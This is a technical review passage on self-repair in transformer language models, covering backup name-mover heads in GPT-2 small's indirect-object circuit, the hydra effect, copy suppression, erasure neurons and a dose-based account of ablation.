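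They applied the method to ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small, testing all 1,024 combinations under mean ablation. Induction head 5.5 and duplicate-token head 3.0 were purely redundant (redundancy 0.226, no synergy), which makes sense because the two heads detect the repeated name by different routes. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head were almost purely synergistic (average synergy 0.383, average redundancy 0.003), which agrees with the serial dependence that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found.

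The evidence is weaker for Aghilar and colleagues' claim that pairs of heads with the same role are mainly redundant. Their ten-head results show more synergy than redundancy, both among name movers (0.272 versus 0.165) and among S-inhibition heads (0.200 versus 0.039).

Aghilar and colleagues also claim that ordinary activation patching barely detects heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11. They score each head by restoring it while the other nine are ablated, whereas the usual knockout ablates one head and leaves the rest intact. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' noising results, all three heads rank in the top 12 of 144. A name mover probably looks useless in Aghilar and colleagues' test because the S-inhibition heads that direct its attention are also ablated.

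The results also change considerably when the analysis covers 26 heads. (This set shares 23 heads with the circuit of Wang and colleagues.)

| Head | Role | Gain with the others ablated, 10 heads | Same, 26 heads | S, 10 heads | S, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.525 | 0.586 | 2.560 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −0.299 | 0.038 | 0.644 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.017 | 1.348 | 2.568 |
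| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.357 | 1.139 | 3.016 |

Some of this is expected, because adding heads to the analysis adds contexts. If the analysis covers every context, the largest gain cannot fall and the smallest cannot rise. But the smallest gain for head 9.6 rose from −1.214 to −1.061. The larger analysis may have missed the relevant context among some 67 million combinations. The prompts may also have differed, which could matter because each run used only 30 prompts, repeated with five random seeds.

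The word "redundant" can also mislead, just as a positive cross-component interaction can. In the 26-head analysis, redundancy scores for pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head average 0.877 higher than their synergy scores. Aghilar and colleagues consider this consistent with the heads' known roles, but neither head can replace the other. The score is high because restoring both heads improves the output less than expected from their separate gains, which can happen either when two heads duplicate each other or when one makes the other more harmful.

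## How backup heads and the hydra effect hide an ablated component

Researchers also discovered self-repair by ablating heads in groups. When a component is ablated, later components change their outputs, which offsets the ablation. Some promote the answer more and others suppress it less, so the ablated component looks less important than it was.

### The discovery of the backup name movers

Wang and colleagues had good reason to think that the three name movers produced most of GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary". These heads attend to the right name with an average probability of 0.59, and they copy nearly any name they attend to. The researchers tested the copying by passing names through each head's output weights, as if the head attended to nothing else. The same name ranked among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

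Ablating all three heads together should therefore have removed most of the preference, but other heads supplied the right name instead. Wang and colleagues called these heads backup name movers. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Wang's team chose the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect on the logit difference exceeded 2% after the ablation, and called this choice arbitrary. The rule did not require a head's effect to have grown.

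The eight backup heads behave in four different ways. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and raise the logits of both. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers John's logit. Head 11.2 attends mostly to the first "John" and raises John's logit, so in the intact model it works against the right answer.

Finding backup head 11.2 required ablating the name movers as a group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no cross-component interaction between it and name mover 9.9 alone (0.008), but its interaction with all three name movers together was 0.596, the largest of any backup head.

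### Where the replacement comes from

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the group ablation in 2026 with zero ablation on four samples of 96 prompts. All the prompts follow one sentence template, which may be why the intact model's logit difference was 2.57 rather than the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues found. Ablating the three name movers lowered it only to 2.29.

The paper also measured how much each group of heads directly shifted the output towards "Mary" and away from "John". The second-to-last row in this table is the total minus the heads' contributions.

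| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| MLPs and everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The figures are rounded, so some don't add up exactly.)

The ablation removed a contribution of 2.52, and changes elsewhere in the model offset about 89% of that loss. The backup heads' contribution tripled, but this provided only about half of the compensation. The other 133 heads provided slightly more, mostly because their combined contribution stopped being negative.

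Negative name mover 10.7 is a likely source of that second change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising this head raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are disabled. This change of 1.52 is larger than the changes for all eight backup heads combined. Head 10.7 normally lowers the logit of the name that the name movers raise, so the change is largely due to erasure weakening when there is less to erase, not a backup head becoming active. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also repeatedly found head 10.7 among the eight heads whose direct contributions rose most.

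To test whether the compensation depended on the backups' response, the paper ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than ablating the name movers alone. The total drop of about 0.85 is still far smaller than the 2.52 the name movers contributed, so most of the compensation doesn't depend on the documented backups changing their outputs.

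The drop caused by freezing them is also only about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution rose. This may be because the final normalisation amplifies what remains in the residual stream after an ablation, which freezing the heads' outputs does not prevent. Other components may also compensate for the frozen backups.

The backups also respond gradually. Scaling down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter raised the average size of the backups' outputs by 4%, 8%, 11% and finally 15%, while the outputs of a matched set of random heads stayed almost constant. Head 10.6's contribution, for example, tripled from 0.07 in the intact model to 0.21 after the full ablation. The 15% increase in output size is small by comparison, which suggests that the backups mainly change the direction of what they write.

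### Joint and separate ablations

*Conditional Co-Ablation* then compared the damage from ablating heads together with the sum of the damage from ablating them one at a time.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single ablations | Joint ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together did almost twice as much damage as expected from ablating each head separately. For random sets of eleven heads, the actual and expected damage were about equal.

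The excess arises between the two groups. Ablating the name movers as a group causes damage of 0.28, and ablating the backups as a group causes damage of 0.30, for a total of 0.58. Ablating both groups together causes damage of 1.30, so there is a positive cross-component interaction of 0.72. Within each group, the joint damage is slightly less than the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone.

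A researcher could therefore give three very different answers about how much these eleven heads matter. Judged by single ablations, the heads account for about a quarter of the logit difference of 2.57. Ablating them together removes about half of it. Their direct contributions add up to 3.09, more than the whole logit difference, because other heads normally lower it.

Even after the joint ablation, the logit difference is about 1.27 and the model still gets 71% of the prompts right. Components outside the eleven heads also compensate, so 1.30 isn't what the eleven contribute in the intact model either.

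### The hydra effect in a larger model

These results concern one narrow task in a small model. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They resample-ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset and measured the effect on the top answer's logit.

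For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would cause. The damage was expected to be at least that large, because an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need.

To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the right answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. They named the increase in the later attention layer the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They concede the name isn't quite accurate, because the model doesn't fully recover.

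### The compensatory effect

McGrath and colleagues summarise the response to an ablation in one number. The compensatory effect of ablating a layer is the total change in the direct effects of all the layers after it:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

When the ablated layer is an attention layer, the sum includes the MLP in the same layer, which comes after it.

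Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to the answer's logit. After its ablation, a later attention layer adds 0.4 more than before, and the later MLPs subtract 0.3 less. The compensatory effect is 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. With the final normalisation fixed, the compensatory effect is the indirect effect when the component is the treatment, since it includes every change in the logit except the loss of the ablated layer's own term.

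The researchers compared each layer's direct effect with its compensatory effect across all prompts. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was roughly linear, so the more a layer contributed on a given prompt, the more the later layers made up for its loss. The slope of a straight-line fit was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation typically fell short of full restoration.

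The fit was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was across prompts, not how much of the loss the model recovered. If the model always restored exactly one tenth of the loss, the fit would explain 100% of the variance.

The most predictable compensation in the study came from MLPs erasing less, not from later attention layers contributing more. The 92% therefore doesn't mainly measure the hydra effect, although the paper's text attributes it to that. As the ablated layer moves deeper into the network, the response shifts from attention layers to MLPs, and at layer 23 almost all of it comes from MLPs.

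The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because their output matters mainly as input to later layers. The last layers have a direct effect, but few layers come after them that could compensate.

The study examined whole attention layers, so it couldn't show which heads were responsible. It also didn't establish whether the later attention layer replaces only the lost direct effect on the logits or also the information that the ablated layer would have passed to other layers.

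### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair depends on ablating whole layers or on using narrow sets of prompts. They ablated one attention head at a time and measured the logit of the correct next token in ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training data. They repeated the measurement in models of several sizes and families.

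They define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If later components did not respond to the ablation, the logit would fall by the full 0.5 and self-repair would be zero. When a head with a positive direct effect has negative self-repair, the ablation has also damaged later components. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

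A head typically has a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so the researchers averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was greatest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though the amount varied considerably. On average the repair was incomplete, so ablating these heads still lowered the logit.

The amount of self-repair varies widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for several heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 20.6 and 22.11 show clear self-repair on average, but the amount on individual tokens ranges from far less than the head's direct effect to far more. For head 20.14, which has substantial direct effects, they found no clear correlation between the direct effect on a token and the damage from ablating the head.

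When self-repair exceeds the ablated component's direct effect, the ablation raises the correct token's logit. Similarly, the logit difference rose when Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised name mover 9.6.

Ablating single heads still gives noisy results. This counts against Rushing and Nanda's earlier suspicion that McGrath and colleagues found weak correlations because ablating an entire layer is so severe, and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. The noise also rules out a simple correction, such as assuming that every late head's measured damage is 30% of its direct effect and scaling it up.

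The amounts of repair in the two studies aren't directly comparable because McGrath and colleagues held the final normalisation fixed, whereas Rushing and Nanda's definition includes any change the normalisation causes. In Rushing and Nanda's results for Pythia-1B, some heads in the last layer show self-repair. Each layer of that model runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so no later head or MLP can compensate for these heads, and the repair can come only from the normalisation.

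### Cancellation without a mediated interaction

It is tempting to describe all self-repair as an interaction between components. Whether this is correct depends on which effects the researcher adds up.

Suppose the output is y = c + b, where c is a component's contribution and b is the contribution of a later component that partly erases it. Let c = 1 and b = −0.7c, so the intact output is 0.3. Ablating c sets it to zero, and the loss divides as follows:

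- Direct loss: c falls to 0 while b stays at −0.7. The output falls from 0.3 to −0.7, a loss of 1.
- Indirect loss: c stays at 1 while b moves to 0, the value it takes when c is ablated. The output rises from 0.3 to 1, a loss of −0.7.
- Total loss: c falls to 0 and b follows it to 0. The output falls from 0.3 to 0, a loss of 0.3.

The direct and indirect effects sum exactly to the total effect, so there is no mediated interaction. The component looks unimportant because ablating it causes a large direct loss and a large indirect gain, which nearly cancel.

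The losses from separate ablations, however, do not add up to the loss from ablating both components. Ablating c alone gives a loss of 0.3. Ablating b alone raises the output to 1, a loss of −0.7. These losses sum to −0.4, but ablating both components gives a loss of 0.3. The sum counts the removal of b's effect twice, because ablating c alone already removes it. The cross-component interaction is 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7.

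McGrath and colleagues describe a second toy model in which the later component, b, is a backup for c. It contributes nothing when c has the value the prompt requires, and supplies that value when c doesn't. If the prompt requires 1, then b is 0 in the intact model and 1 after c is ablated.

| | Eraser | Switch-on backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact output | 0.3 | 1 |
| Direct loss from ablating c | 1 | 1 |
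| Indirect loss from ablating c | −0.7 | −1 |
| Total loss from ablating c | 0.3 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating b alone | −0.7 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single ablations | −0.4 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating both | 0.3 | 1 |
| Cross-component interaction | 0.7 | 1 |

The direct and indirect losses again sum exactly to the total, even though the switch is nonlinear. Since y is c plus b, changes in c and b always add, whatever caused b to change. The same is true of a transformer's logits when the researcher fixes the final normalisation. Compensation then hides an ablated component by cancelling its direct loss, and the effects of ablating components separately can still fail to sum to the effect of ablating them together. If the normalisation can vary, it rescales every term, and the direct and indirect losses may not sum to the total either.

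The cross-component interaction is positive in both columns, so a researcher can't tell from its sign whether b erases c or replaces it. Ablating b alone distinguishes the two cases here, because it helps when b is an eraser and has no effect when b is a dormant backup.

Patching between two prompts also distinguishes the two toy models. Suppose the value needed on the corrupted prompt is 0, so that c is 0 there. With the eraser, noising c and denoising c both change the output by 0.3, so the pure indirect effect (PIE) equals the total indirect effect (TIE) and the mediated interaction is zero. With the switch-on backup, noising c has no effect because the backup supplies the missing 1. Denoising c changes the output by 1, because c adds 1 and the backup now has nothing to supply. The mediated interaction is therefore −1.

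A switch-on backup therefore produces a mediated interaction when the prompt is the treatment, but not when the component is. These results are consistent because the two decompositions divide up different changes. Name mover 9.9, whose PIE is far larger than its TIE, is closer to the switch-on pattern than to a proportional eraser. It fits that pattern only partly, because the backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation* responded gradually as the name movers weakened, whereas the toy backup supplies its full contribution as soon as c differs from the expected value.

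McGrath and colleagues' straight-line fit can't distinguish erasure from backup. An eraser that normally removes 70% of a layer's contribution and a backup that replaces 70% of any missing contribution would both restore 70% of the lost contribution on every prompt. The researchers could tell them apart only by checking whether the later layers had been pushing against the answer before the ablation.

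### Which documented backups respond

*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows that the eight documented backup heads together triple their direct contribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report results for individual heads that seem to conflict with this. They measured each head's TIE on 1,000 pairs of prompts, first in the intact model and then with the three name movers ablated.

| Head | Behaviour | TIE, intact | TIE, name movers ablated | Change |
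|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 9.7 | Writes against "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | Raises both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 10.2 | Raises both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
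| 11.2 | Raises "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers barely change. The fourth, head 10.6, is the example *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives of a dormant backup. Head 10.2, which doesn't closely resemble a name mover, rises from about 0.05 to 0.31. The eight changes total 1.06, of which the four heads that resemble name movers contribute about a tenth. More than half comes from head 11.2, which goes from harming performance to helping it.

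Both papers, however, find that the backup heads as a group matter more after the name movers are ablated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating a single backup head reduces performance by an average of 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 without the name movers. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data, the averages are 0.056 and 0.189. The evidence for this group-level change is therefore fairly strong, but the papers disagree about which heads count as backups.

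Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0. They read the residual stream before any name mover writes to it, so ablating the name movers can't change their outputs. Their effect on the answer can change only if later parts of the model process the same output differently. Neither is therefore a backup head in the sense of a head that changes its output to compensate for others. They could still pass Wang and colleagues' test, which required a sufficiently large direct effect after the ablation, not an increase.

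Heads 10.1 and 10.10 could respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, but it is less clear whether they do. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects, and the tripling in *Conditional Co-Ablation* is also a rise in direct contribution. TIE is a total effect, which includes the reactions of everything downstream, so compensation can hide a backup head just as it hides a name mover. If head 10.10 wrote 0.2 more towards "Mary" after the name movers were ablated, but later components also offset 0.2 more of the loss of that head, its TIE would not change.

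The ablations also differ. Zero ablation removes everything the name movers write. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead inserted outputs from a prompt with three unrelated names, so the name movers probably still wrote a name, just not "Mary" or "John". Wang and colleagues' mean ablation keeps the information that a head is writing a name but removes which name it is. A backup head that responds to the absence of any name could therefore respond strongly to zero ablation and weakly to the other two, while one that responds to the absence of "Mary" in particular could respond to all three.

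The results so far support calling heads 10.2, 10.6, 11.2 and 11.9 backups by total effect, although the increase for 11.9 is small and 11.2 goes from harmful to helpful. Measuring the direct contribution and total effect of 10.1 and 10.10 on the same prompts, under each of the three kinds of ablation, would settle whether they are backups.

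## What produces self-repair

Researchers have traced self-repair to the final normalisation, to attention heads that suppress whatever the model is about to predict, and to individual MLP neurons. They disagree about whether these are separate mechanisms. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, while Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one.

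### Repair by normalisation

Removing a component usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up the remaining components' contributions to the logits. This effect doesn't require any later head or MLP to change its output.

Suppose the stream has two entries, and the logit is the first entry divided by the stream's length. One head writes (2, 1) and everything else adds up to (1, 1). The stream is then (3, 2), with a length of √13 ≈ 3.61, and the logit is 3 ÷ 3.61 = 0.83. Ablating the head leaves (1, 1). If the researcher freezes the length at 3.61, the logit falls to 0.28, a loss of 0.55, which is the head's direct effect. In an ordinary ablation the length also falls to √2 ≈ 1.41, so the logit falls only to 0.71, a loss of about 0.12. Normalisation has therefore repaired more than three quarters of the head's direct effect.

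Rushing and Nanda derive a formula for a head with nothing but the normalisation after it. With S as the stream's size before the ablation and S' as its size afterwards,

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in the head's direct effect

Subtracting the change in direct effect, as their definition of self-repair requires, leaves

repair = (S/S' − 1) × the logit that would remain if the size were frozen

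In the example, this is 1.55 × 0.28 = 0.43. The second form shows that normalisation multiplies the contribution of the rest of the model, so it repairs the answer only if the rest of the model still favours that answer. If the remaining components favour the wrong name, a smaller stream makes the error worse.

Real streams shrink far less than this one, but their logits are also much larger. If S/S' is 1.02, a logit difference of 10 between two tokens grows by 0.2, while a single head's direct effect is often no more than about 1. One head in Pythia-160M was tested on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The stream shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

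The type of ablation matters because it affects how much the residual stream shrinks. Zero ablation deletes a component's output, which shortens the stream even if that output is at right angles to everything else. Resampling replaces the output with another vector, so the stream shrinks mainly when the original output pointed the same way as the rest, which is likely when several components are predicting the same token. Zero ablation can shrink the stream so much that the correct token's logit rises, as Rushing and Nanda found with a last-layer head that had been helping to predict that token.

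### Three estimates that measure different things

The published figures for normalisation's share of self-repair seem to conflict, but they have different denominators.

| Study | Intervention | What the figure is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample-ablate one head on ordinary text | The ablated head's direct effect | Normalisation restores about 30% on average |
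| Ahmad and colleagues | Give one or two neurons the values they have on an opposite prompt | The change in another neuron's contribution | Normalisation explains at most 4.5% |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Ablate the three name movers with normalisation fixed | The growth in the backup heads' importance | About 80% of the growth remains |

The 30% is a rough figure. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects, divided the repair from normalisation by the direct effect on each token, and capped the result between 0 and 100%. Without the cap and token selection, a few extreme ratios dominated the average. They note that the capped figure could partly reflect normalisation more than replacing the head on 30% of tokens, rather than replacing 30% of it on a typical token. Their paper also sometimes calls the figure a share of self-repair, which is a different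 quantity. If a head adds 1.0 to the logit, normalisation restores 0.3 and later components restore another 0.3, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

The 4.5% comes from an intervention in which Ahmad and colleagues replace a value with one from another prompt instead of deleting it. At their strongest settings, the inserted value is larger than the original, so the residual stream can grow. On true statements in Qwen2.5-7B, it grew enough to weaken every later component's direct contribution by about 11%. They say that their result does not carry over to deletions.

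The two figures would differ even with the same intervention, because normalisation scales everything by the same factor. A 2% increase adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.002 to a neuron's contribution of 0.1. Normalisation can therefore restore a good part of the logit while explaining almost none of the change in any one neuron. The 4.5% is the largest value across three neurons, one from each of three models.

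*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests whether the IOI backup heads are an artefact of normalisation. Fixing the normalisation removed 20% of the growth in the backups' importance scores. This 20% can't be read as normalisation's share of the repaired logit, because the score is the squared size of a head's effect on the output distribution. The growth of other heads fell even more, which made the backups easier to pick out. The chance that a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head rose from 94.1% to 98.3%.

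The results suggest that normalisation contributes substantially to repairing the logits after a deletion, but does not explain why particular heads and neurons start to contribute more.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that negative name mover 10.7 is useful on ordinary text, although it lowers the logit of the right name on IOI. In "All's fair in love and war", earlier components predict "love" again after "and" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 reads this prediction from the residual stream, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

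They tested both steps in the head's weights. When they gave the head the direction in the stream that predicts a given token, it attended to that token more than to any other for 95.7% of the vocabulary. When they made it attend to a given token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. They then removed everything the head does except these two steps, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across web text remained.

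On IOI, this rule is enough to produce self-repair without a dedicated repair mechanism. Ablating the name movers stops the model from strongly predicting "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses that name less, which offsets part of the ablation's effect.

McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the repair this explains by measuring every later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the three name movers. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total change. The measurement compares attention heads only with one another, so it doesn't include any repair by normalisation.

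The 39% figure is consistent with the results in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, where the heads' contributions rose by 2.28 in total and heads outside the documented backups supplied 1.17 of this. If the two negative name movers supplied 39% of the total rise there too, they would account for about 0.9, or three quarters of the 1.17.

Most of the remaining repair comes from heads that weren't suppressing anything. McDougall and colleagues call them backup heads because they imitate the ablated head, and found that they work by a different mechanism. The direction in the stream that predicts the name "Mary" had little effect on self-repair, so the backup heads probably respond mainly to something else that the name movers write.

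### Erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues found that whole MLP layers lower the answer's logit less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. In Pythia-160M they resample-ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer. They then took the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most and identified the neuron that repaired the most on each. Before the ablation, this neuron had usually lowered the correct token's logit, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised it. After the ablation, the neuron lowered it less.

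The effect is concentrated in few neurons. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet for one head the single most active repairer made up at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. (These were again tokens where the head had its largest direct effects.)

There doesn't seem to be a fixed set of repair neurons. Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired the most on each of the best-repaired tokens in Pythia-160M, and no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists. This may be because each neuron suppresses its own group of related words, so which neurons act depends on what the head was predicting.

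These results don't give a share of self-repair that can be compared with the 39% for copy suppression. The researchers picked the strongest repairers on each token after seeing the result, so those neurons will always look important. Perhaps 40% of the layer's neurons also change slightly, in both directions, and the changes largely cancel, so the few largest repairers can add up to more than the whole layer's repair. Llama-7B is also a partial exception to the erasure pattern, because only its top repairing neuron had typically been working against the correct token before the ablation.

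Erasure has to be tested causally, since a later neuron may oppose a head's output merely because both respond to the same earlier signal. In that case, ablating the head leaves the neuron unchanged, so the neuron contributes no self-repair.

### Ablation as a dose

An ablation experiment usually compares only the intact and ablated model, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to the other's output. Ahmad and colleagues separated the two possibilities by changing a component's output in steps.

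In their task, a model judges whether a factual statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false counterpart worded the same except for one fact. The outcome is the logit of the correct verdict minus that of the incorrect one. In each of four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that carry slightly more than half of the total effect.

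For a given prompt, let the midpoint be halfway between the core neuron's values on that prompt and on its partner. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose of

λ = (v − midpoint) ÷ (the neuron's usual value on this prompt − midpoint)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes what distinguishes true from false, and −1 gives it the value it has on the partner prompt.

Suppose the neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of (0 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3) = −1.5, which reverses the signal and makes it 1.5 times as large. On the false statement, the dose is (0 − 3) ÷ (1 − 3) = +1.5, which strengthens the neuron's false signal. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 3.4, mean ablation on the true statement is a dose of +0.2, which leaves a fifth of the signal. But for another pair with values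 of 3.2 and 2.8, inserting the same 3.4 on the true statement is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal.

The paper's title comes from this arithmetic. Every standard ablation applies a dose, but its size depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation doses reached 5.1. On IOI, the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs for name mover 9.6 and 8% for name mover 9.9.

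### Counterweights and relays

With the core held at each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of components after it. They replaced a later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core had received the same dose, and recorded how much the correct verdict's lead fell. This is noising, carried out inside a model that has already been altered. They found that a component's contribution, E, roughly follows a straight line:

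E = own + γλ

"Own" is what the component contributes regardless of the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more to the right answer as the core weakens. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and contributes less as the core weakens.

The fitted lines for three neurons show how much members of these groups can differ. Each entry in the last three columns is the neuron's contribution in logits.

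| Neuron | Own | γ | λ = +1 (intact) | λ = 0 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27.13033 | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral 24.4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Qwen 27.15192 | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.100 |

The first neuron behaves like an eraser. It works against the correct verdict at every dose in the table, but much less so when the core's signal reverses. The second makes almost no net contribution in the intact model because, according to the fitted line, its own contribution and its response to the core cancel. This balance shifts as soon as the core weakens, so a comparison of only the intact and ablated states would make the neuron look like a dormant backup. The third neuron is a relay.

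The size of the effect varies greatly between models. On true statements in Gemma, reversing the core's signal cut the correct verdict's lead by about 2.8, while one counterweight went from lowering that lead by 1.42 to raising it by 0.47. In Llama, the contribution of the neuron that the paper features changed by only 0.06. Normalisation can't explain the counterweight's change of sign in Gemma, because rescaling a negative contribution leaves it negative.

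### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that come after the core and report that 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays, follow the law. They counted a component as following the law if its γ differed reliably from zero. This test shows that a component responds to the core, but showing that the response is linear requires other evidence.

That evidence comes from a prediction test. The researchers fitted each line to the responses at doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at +½ and −½. The lines were typically off by about 9% of a component's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A response that switched sharply would have failed this test, but a gently curved one would have passed, because both new doses lie between old ones. A curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements considerably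 better than the line did, though the curvature was small. Beyond −1, most components' responses level off and the line overshoots.

The weights partly predict the strength of the response. Neurons whose input weights align with what the core writes tend to have a larger γ, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This alignment predicts a neuron's contribution in the intact model about as well, so the relationship isn't specific to compensation.

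The paper also tests the law on IOI, where other researchers had chosen the task and nearly all the components. The core consists of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. The test covers ten heads in layers 10 and 11, which are late enough to respond to the core. Seven of these heads follow the law, and all seven are counterweights.

| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | γ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
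| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Not in the circuit | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No clear response |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No clear response |

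(Ahmad and colleagues list head 11.6 as a backup, but it isn't among the eight that Wang and colleagues documented.)

Head 10.7's response is seven times larger than the next largest. Among the backups, 11.2 and 10.2 respond the most, and they also changed the most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. The two studies' results differ for head 10.6, whose importance rose clearly in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' study. Ahmad and colleagues left name mover 10.0 free to respond, which may explain some of the difference.

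The count of seven is not very stable. All ten heads pass under a different measure of their contributions, the one used for the four larger models. If the fit leaves out the intact model, two of the ten no longer pass, and a head that comes before the core, and so can't respond to it, starts to pass.

### One explanation or several

Much of the disagreement between the two papers is about what counts as an explanation. The dose law describes how a component's contribution changes with the core's signal, but not what the component reads or how it produces the change. A copy-suppressing head, an erasure neuron and a gradual backup can all have a negative γ, and any smooth response is nearly linear over a short enough range. So the law can hold for all of them even if their mechanisms are as varied as Rushing and Nanda thought. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether counterweights compute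 something different after the core changes, or whether later components use the same output differently.

Their stronger claim is that compensation is already present before an ablation, which releases it rather than recruiting new components. This fits head 10.7 well, and also the gradual response that *Conditional Co-Ablation* found in the IOI backups. But they acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out a component that responds only once another has failed. Normalisation is also a clear exception for deletions, since it repairs even last-layer heads that have no later head or MLP to act as a counterweight.

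Rushing and Nanda's main evidence against a simple rule was that the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the dose in a resample ablation is random, so even a component with a fixed γ will appear to repair by random amounts. This probably explains some of the variation. But they fit their lines to averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, which provide little evidence about whether individual prompts would show the same amount of repair at the same dose.

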